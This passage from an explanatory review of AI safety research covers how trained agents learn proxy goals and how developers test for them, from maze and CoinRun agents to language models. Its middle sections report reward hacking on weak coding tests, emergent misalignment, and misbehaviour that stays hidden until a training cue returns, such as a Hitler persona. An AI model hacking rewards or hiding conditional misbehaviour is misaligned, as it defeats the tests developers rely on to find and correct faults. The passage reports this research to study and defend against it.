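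The experiment provides less evidence about whether the method can find unknown proxies. GPT-4 usually named the cheese's location among several possible problems, such as larger mazes and moving walls. The researchers already knew that the location was the problem, so they acted on that suggestion. They also had mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the original reward would have been correct, so they could have trained the agent in those. Nait El Barj and Sautory intend the method for cases where designers can't change the training environment or can't obtain the reward in new ones. Even then, someone must be able to run the agent in the new environments to collect examples.

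### Inferring what a demonstration was for

Robots that learn rewards from demonstrations face a similar ambiguity. If a person shows a robot how to put a paintbrush in a bag, the robot may learn to value packing paintbrushes when the person wanted it to pack art supplies. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer the person's purpose and then extend the learned reward to new objects.

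GIFT gives GPT-4o a few demonstrations together with movements that the person did not prefer, such as the shortest path in the same scene, and asks what intent explains the difference. The user does not have to state it. When the robot later meets a new object, GPT-4o decides whether the object is relevant to that intent. If so, GIFT treats it as the matching object from training, and otherwise as a distractor. The reward for a new trajectory $\xi'$ is then

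$$\tilde R(\xi') = R\big(f(\xi')\big),$$

where $R$ is the reward learned from the demonstrations and $f$ replaces new objects with their training equivalents. Under the intent "pack art supplies", modelling clay counts as a paintbrush and earns the paintbrush's reward. A toothbrush counts as a distractor, despite its similar name and shape.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tabletop tasks with more than 50 objects, using different objects for training and testing. They measured how often the reward was higher for the preferred trajectory in a pair. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on packing a bag and filling a drawer, and by 7% on the two simpler tasks. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by description, or with the same language model but no inferred intent. The last comparison suggests that inferring the intent helped.

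In the simulated tests, a known reward function generated the preferred trajectories, so no people were involved. Amin and colleagues also recreated two of the tasks on a real robot arm, using physical demonstrations. They checked which of four possible movements the reward ranked highest, and found that it favoured the right objects.

The demonstrations may not settle the intent either. Packing a paintbrush is consistent with both "pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies", but only the first includes modelling clay. GPT-4o then uses its general knowledge to choose which reading the robot adopts. Inverse reward design would keep both readings as possibilities, whereas GIFT commits to one. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may infer an intent that is too broad or too narrow, and that GIFT neither estimates its confidence nor asks the user. A user who said "art supplies"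 would avoid the problem in this case. The tests also gave the language model correct written descriptions of every object, which a robot relying on cameras may not have.

### Changing the instruction under which a model earns its reward

When a coding model earns a reward by exploiting a weak test, it could learn any of several lessons. Suppose the task is to write a function that finds the largest number in a list, and the only test uses a list whose largest number is 8. A function that always returns 8 passes. The model might learn to exploit similar tests, or it might learn more generally that breaking rules earns rewards.

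Training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. In earlier experiments, models fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in models that had learned to exploit their rewards, or "reward hack", during the company's production reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

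Telling the model during training that such exploits were allowed reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that models learn to associate reward hacking with bad character from their pretraining data, and that the instruction interrupts this association. Anthropic recommended the technique, called inoculation prompting, and reported that it had started using it to train its Claude models.

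Two papers from 2025, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, studied the idea in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate fixed examples. In the one summarised on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers added a request for the exploit to every training prompt and removed it at test time. Models trained on the unchanged prompts learned to exploit tests, but models trained with the request still wrote correct solutions. The paper by Tan and colleagues shows that the effect can be selective. Every training response was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English when the instruction was absent.

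One explanation is that the instruction turns disobedience into obedience, so training does not teach the model to be less obedient in general. In an online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project describes this as the original theory, but now favours the view that the instruction makes the model behave at least as badly as the training examples, which leaves little for training to reinforce.

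Simple arithmetic shows how this could work. Suppose a model chooses between an honest solution and an exploit, and picks the exploit with probability $p$. Training on an example of the exploit raises the exploit's score in proportion to $1-p$. If the instruction raises $p$ from 0.05 to 0.9, $1-p$ falls from 0.95 to 0.10. The same example then changes the model about a tenth as much, so less can carry over to prompts without the instruction.

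This would also explain why the wording matters in fine-tuning. Mallen observes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that the fine-tuning experiments needed fairly specific instructions, such as asking for code that works only on the given test, whereas Anthropic's general instructions worked in reinforcement learning. To write a specific instruction, the developer must know the exploit in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the exploit itself while following the instruction, so a general instruction must already have made that exploit reasonably likely.

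Inoculation doesn't correct the reward, so the exploit still earns reward during training, and the prompt now encourages it. Kohonen therefore argues in *Vili Kohonen's Shortform* that developers should use inoculation to limit what a model learns from flawed data, not to remedy reward hacking itself.

### Sampling under one instruction and training under another

Azarbal and colleagues proposed a related method, recontextualisation, in late 2025. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, the model first produces responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour. It is then trained on those responses as if it had written them under a prompt that permits misbehaviour. This is meant to teach the model to behave well even when its instructions allow it to misbehave.

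| Method | Prompt when the model writes the response | Prompt when training updates the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Neutral | Neutral |
| Inoculation in reinforcement learning | Permits the exploit | Permits the exploit |
| Recontextualisation | Discourages the exploit | Permits the exploit |

Recontextualisation should produce fewer exploits to reinforce, because the first prompt discourages them. However, the model trains on responses it might not have written under the second prompt, and this mismatch may be a drawback. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried rewriting the prompts of finished episodes to permit hacking and then fine-tuning on them. Misalignment remained, especially in agentic tests. But their method did not first discourage the exploits, so the result doesn't show that recontextualisation would fail in the same way.

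### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

Inoculation relies on a difference between training prompts and later ones, so the model may merely have learned when to misbehave. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even an arbitrary fixed prompt in training can stop a learned trait from appearing without that prompt. Some of the apparent benefit of inoculation may therefore come from the change of prompt rather than the instruction's meaning. Wanted traits can also become weaker. The size of the effect depended strongly on the set-up, so Riché and Warncke could not give a general estimate. Varying the wording of the instruction sometimes restored the wanted traits, but often brought back the unwanted ones too.

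Dubiński and colleagues looked for such conditional behaviour after three common remedies: mixing bad training data with harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and changing the prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. They asked models general questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without a cue from training. For the insecure-code models in the first three rows, the cue was a request to format the answer as Python code.

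| Model and training | Misaligned answers without the cue (%) | With the cue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat | Under 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Under 2.1 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4.1, Hitler persona with an inoculation prompt | 6 | 13 |

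The size of the effect varied greatly. Later training on harmless chats left very little misbehaviour, even with the cue. In the teaching experiment, GPT-4o gave 0.3% misaligned answers, compared with 7.1% for GPT-4.1. But in the mixtures, a standard test would have missed most of the problem.

The persona experiment shows that the cues can be hard to predict. The training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format said "Hitler" 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them said "Hitler" in at most 1% of responses when the prompt was absent at test time, but in close to 100% when it was present. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the persona in many responses,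 although it means the opposite. A second inoculation prompt worked much better, and only very similar wording brought the persona back.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't directly contradict Anthropic's results. Dubiński and colleagues tested two features that bring fine-tuning closer to reinforcement learning. In the first test, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt that asked for them. With the prompt restored, 21.6% of its answers to the general questions were misaligned if it had trained on another model's false answers, compared with 11.6% if it had trained on its own. After it trained on its own answers, slightly different prompts no longer had any effect. Training on its own responses also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

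The second feature was written reasoning, which Anthropic's models produced throughout training. In a similar trivia experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, misaligned answers under the restored prompt fell from 18.4% in the original version to 3.1% when the training examples included reasoning. The reasoning itself accounts for only part of that drop, because training on examples with empty reasoning markers already lowered the rate to 6.3%. The reasoning may help by giving an innocent explanation for each false answer, such as that the user asked for one.

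Both results make it plausible that inoculation works better in Anthropic's setting than in ordinary fine-tuning. They don't show how much conditional misbehaviour remains in that setting, because Anthropic's main tests left out the training instruction and Dubiński and colleagues did no reinforcement learning. A developer could include the instruction in tests, but the persona experiment suggests that other prompts may need testing too.

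## Testing and predicting what a trained agent will pursue

After training, a developer still has to find out which goal the agent learned. The usual test runs the agent on new contexts from the same source as the training set, and it can easily miss a proxy goal.

### Why a random test misses the fault

Suppose 1 level in 1,000 is distinguishing, meaning that an agent pursuing the proxy goal loses reward there. The chance that a random test of 500 levels contains no such level, and so can't reveal the proxy goal, is $0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$. A 95% chance of including at least one distinguishing level takes about 3,000 levels. Even then, a single failure in 3,000 levels looks like an ordinary mistake.

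A developer can avoid this by building distinguishing levels on purpose and reporting the results on them separately. If the agent pursues the intended goal in all $n$ of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate $p$ is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05,$$

which is roughly $3/n$. With 300 levels and no failures, the bound is about 1%. With three failures in 300, it rises to about 2.6%.

The bound applies only to levels drawn in the same way as those in the test. If the test always puts the coin in the last fifth of the level, 300 successes give no bound for coins near the start. The bound also applies only to the trained network that was tested, because a second training run with different random initial parameters could produce an agent with a different goal.

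A failure rate of 1% on distinguishing levels can lead to very different overall failure rates in use, depending on how common those levels are. If 1 level in 1,000 is distinguishing, pursuing the wrong goal causes a failure in 1 level in 100,000. If a distribution shift makes 90% of levels distinguishing, the rate rises to almost 1 in 100.

### Building a test that separates goals

The developer first lists the rival goals, as in the earlier check of a training set, and then looks for situations where they require different actions. In a maze, the clearest such situation is at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) call this the decision square in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The agent's move there shows which way it is heading, even if it later gets stuck. Mazes without a decision square can't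 separate the two goals, so they don't belong in the test.

Each pair of possible goals may need its own test to tell them apart. In CoinRun, moving the coin ruled out "get the coin", but only the test with a wall that the agent could pass through distinguished "go right" from "go to the wall".

The test also has to measure competence separately from choice. Suppose two agents each reach the cheese in 60 of 100 mazes. The first goes to the corner in 38 of the others and gets stuck in 2, while the second goes to the corner in 3 and gets stuck in 37. Their scores are equal, but the first agent probably has the wrong goal and the second can't navigate well. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and stuck agents in ordinary levels, and missed coins in levels where the coin had been moved. They compared the miss rate with the rate for an invisible coin, because an agent that ignores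 coins will still run into some.

An agent's competence at the proxy goal does not show that it could achieve a different goal. For example, an agent that can always reach the top right corner may be unable to find its way into a dead end at the bottom left. To address this, Everitt and colleagues proposed estimating the agent's abilities in separate controlled tasks, working out the best it could do with those abilities, and comparing its behaviour with that standard.

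Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, applied several such controls to GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The model moved through a grid, drawn as text, towards a goal square. It chose worse moves in larger grids and in grids with more walls, so a failure in a large maze says little about what it was pursuing. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. (A mouse with a preference for the top right corner should fail this check, since rotating the maze moves the cheese but not the preference.)

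They then added objects that looked like goals but had no use. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves took it closer to the key. In another grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key and 76% of runs in matching grids without it. With about 100 pairs of runs, that difference could be due to chance. The prompt had explained what keys and doors do, which may have made the key seem relevant.

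### Predicting choices between unfamiliar objects

These tests show what one agent does after training, but it would be more useful to predict this from the agent's training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to do so with agents in small mazes. During training, each agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Some agents had one training stage of 3 million steps, and others had a second stage with a different goal object.

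The 12 possible goal objects combined three colours with four shapes. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each and 96 on two objects in sequence. For the later part of the study, they trained another 190 agents with distractors, which are objects that earn no reward.

At test time, each maze contained two objects. Adding a new colour and two new shapes gave 24 objects, or 276 possible pairs. Brown and Young ran each agent 100 times on every pair and recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

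Training had never required a consistent ranking of these objects, so an agent could have preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. To check for consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score $V$ for each agent, using the Elo system known from chess. The predicted chance that the agent chooses object A over object B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}.$$

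A lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance that the agent chooses the higher-scoring object, and a lead of 400 to a 91% chance. When fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairings, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairings, excluding near-ties. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, even between objects they had never trained on.

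Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the walls were also black. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred other crosses to other red objects, but an agent trained on red diamonds preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. The earlier maze agent that picked the yellow gem over the red line also chose by colour. A designer therefore cannot assume that a preference for shape over colour in one maze game will hold in another.

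Preferences from earlier training also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger and the preference for the new feature developed less. After training on red diamonds and then red crosses, an agent valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Reversing the order of two goals could change the final preferences considerably when the goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect otherwise.

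### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small model of how preferences form, which they call latent policy gradients. It describes an object by a list $\phi$ of ones and zeros that shows which of ten features it has. The value of the object to the agent is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w.$$

The ten numbers in $w$ are the latent variables, which change during training. The matrix $S$ is fixed and determines how easily the agent learns to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects the value of another. If the maze contains only this object, the predicted chance that the agent reaches it is $e^v/(1+e^v)$.

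For each training stage, the model changes $w$ in small steps that make the agent more likely to reach that stage's goal. A bonus for randomness, weighted by $\tau$, keeps the goal's value from growing forever. If the stage has no distractor and runs long enough, the value settles at $1/\tau$. Starting from $w_0$, the result is

$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^\top \phi \rVert^2}\, S^\top \phi.$$

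This is a projection that moves $w$ the shortest distance needed to give the goal a value of $1/\tau$. The next stage starts from the new $w$.

Suppose there are only two features, red and cross. Let $S$ have 1 for red and 2 for cross on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, let $\tau = 0.5$, and let $w$ start at zero. The goal is a red cross, so $\phi = (1, 1)$, $S^\top\phi = (1, 2)$ and $\lVert S^\top\phi\rVert^2 = 5$. The target value is 2, so

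$$w = \tfrac{2}{5}(1, 2) = (0.4,\ 0.8).$$

Multiplying by $S$ gives a value of 0.4 for red and 1.6 for cross. The two values add up to the target, and the cross accounts for most of it. If the agent is then offered a blue cross and a red ring, and blue and ring have no value, the model predicts that it will reach the cross first 67% of the time, the ring first 20% and neither 13%.

In a second stage, the goal is a red blob with no distinctive shape, so $\phi = (1, 0)$. The table gives the final values for each order of training.

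| Training | Value of red | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Red cross, then red blob | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Red blob, then red cross | 2.0 | 0 |

In the second row, the later stage raises the value of red but not of the cross, so the earlier preference persists. In the third row, the agent already values red at 2 when it first meets a red cross, so the goal is already at its target value and the agent never learns to value crosses. The real agents showed a weaker version of this effect because their first goals also had a shape, which acquired some of the value.

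The real $S$ also has entries off the diagonal, which allow training on one feature to change the value of another. Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers (the entries of $S$, $\tau$ and a starting value for $w$) to the choices of all 298 agents. The fitted strengths are 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black, while those in the two-feature example are 4 for cross and 1 for red. The fitted values agree with the behaviour of the agents trained on red crosses and on red diamonds.

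### How well the training history predicts choices

The next table compares the model with simpler alternatives by the average KL divergence between the observed and predicted outcomes, so lower is better. For the middle column, Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training histories at a time. For the last column, they fitted each model only to agents with one training stage and predicted the choices of agents with two.

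| Model | Held-out histories | Two stages predicted from one |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Same, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Same, using only the last goal | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance of every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Predictions based only on the last goal are clearly worse, so the earlier stage matters. But a model that treats both goals as learned at the same time does nearly as well as the full model. The gap of 0.002 on held-out histories is smaller than the standard error of about 0.003. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for little of the variation, and that their model may not describe them fully. Order seems to matter more in the last column, where the models were trained without any two-stage agents.

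The full model correctly predicted the preferred object in 88% of pairings in the data used to fit it, again excluding near-ties. The figure fell to 79% when Brown and Young also excluded runs in which the agent reached neither object. Part of the model's success therefore comes from predicting whether an agent will reach either object.

All of the agents worked in mazes and used the same network architecture and training algorithm. Brown and Young trained each one with a single random seed, so a difference between two particular agents could be due to chance, though the averages over many training histories are fairly reliable. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. In these mazes, the researchers chose the features, and every goal was a combination of them. Brown and Young hope to extend the approach to systems trained in many stages, but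 nobody has a comparable list of features for a language model.

### Looking inside a maze-solving network

An agent that walks past the cheese may not have noticed it, or may have noticed it and gone elsewhere, and behaviour alone can't show which. To find out, Mini and colleagues examined the internals of one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes where the cheese was always in a five-by-five region at the top right.

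Mini and colleagues first studied the mouse's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes that had a decision square and cheese outside that region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it would be inaccurate to describe this agent as simply going to the corner. A statistical model with three distances as inputs predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese". The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was near the corner, a short walk from the decision square, or close to that square in a straight line. Straight-line distance helped to predict the choice even after accounting for the length of the walk, although it shouldn't matter to a mouse that has to walk around walls. They infer that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it.

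About halfway through the network, the image of the maze has become 128 grids of numbers, called channels. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of these channels mark the position of the cheese. To test whether the network uses them, they replaced the numbers in these channels with numbers from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore seem to affect the mouse mostly through the position of the cheese, though other information has some influence.

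They could also redirect the mouse without retraining the network. Raising one activation out of 32,768 often sent the mouse towards the matching part of the maze, as if there were cheese there. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, but moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find.

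A second kind of edit affected the two goals separately. Mini and colleagues took the network's activations for a maze with cheese, minus its activations for the same maze without cheese, and subtracted this difference while the mouse was moving. This made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, and it often acted as if the cheese were invisible. Adding a similar difference for the corner made it more likely to head there. However, adding the cheese difference did not attract the mouse more strongly to cheese, and subtracting the corner difference did not make it avoid the corner.

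This inspection shows, as a behavioural test could not, that the network has a usable record of where the cheese is, so a failure to detect cheese is unlikely to explain most of its trips to the corner. In CoinRun, by contrast, Trinh and colleagues suspected that their agent's features did not represent the coin at all. An agent that already represents the goal may need only to use that information differently, whereas one that does not has to learn to recognise the goal.

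Arghal and colleagues give two further reasons to examine an agent's internals. An agent may fail a test because it lacks ability, and an agent with the wrong goal may behave well during a test because doing so serves that goal. They applied probes, small networks trained to extract information from a larger one, to the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. A move that looks wrong on the real grid may therefore be sensible given the goal's position on that map, in which case it would reflect an error of perception rather than a different goal.

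However, inspecting a network depends on knowing what to look for. Mini and colleagues already knew that the cheese and the corner were the likely goals, and their network had 3.5 million parameters and internal grids that resemble the maze. Researchers who haven't thought of a proxy can miss it as easily when inspecting a network as when listing test situations.

### Whether the agent has a goal at all

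Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Under one common definition, from MacDermott and colleagues, a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimising for that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

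Some of their counterexamples are technical. In a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. They accept that better definitions could handle such cases. A harder problem is how finely to describe the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that relieves hunger, and each description can be split into narrower ones. Looking inside the network doesn't solve this, because the researcher still has to decide which goal an internal state represents.

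No finite set of tests will single out one description of what an agent pursues. In CoinRun, even a test that separates "get the coin" from "go right" leaves other questions open, such as whether the agent would go for a coin of another colour.

A developer only needs a description that predicts the agent's choices in the situations that matter, even if other descriptions also fit. Brown and Young's results show that this is possible in at least one setting. A set of scores predicted their agents' choices in held-out pairings of unfamiliar objects, which it couldn't have done if the agents had chosen erratically. The scores are still just a model that fits the behaviour, as Rajcic and Søgaard could point out, but a model that correctly predicts new choices is useful whether or not anything in the network should be called a "goal".

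The usefulness of such a summary depends on how widely it applies. Brown and Young's held-out pairings used the same 24 objects and the same kind of maze as the pairings that produced the scores, so they provide no evidence about other environments. Rajcic and Søgaard's objection is also stronger when several agents interact. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may walk away from it as a bluff, and interpreting that move requires modelling what each mouse expects the other to do, which soon becomes intractable. The agents in the Hugging Face incident adopted goals from one another, so testing each one alone might not have predicted what they did together.
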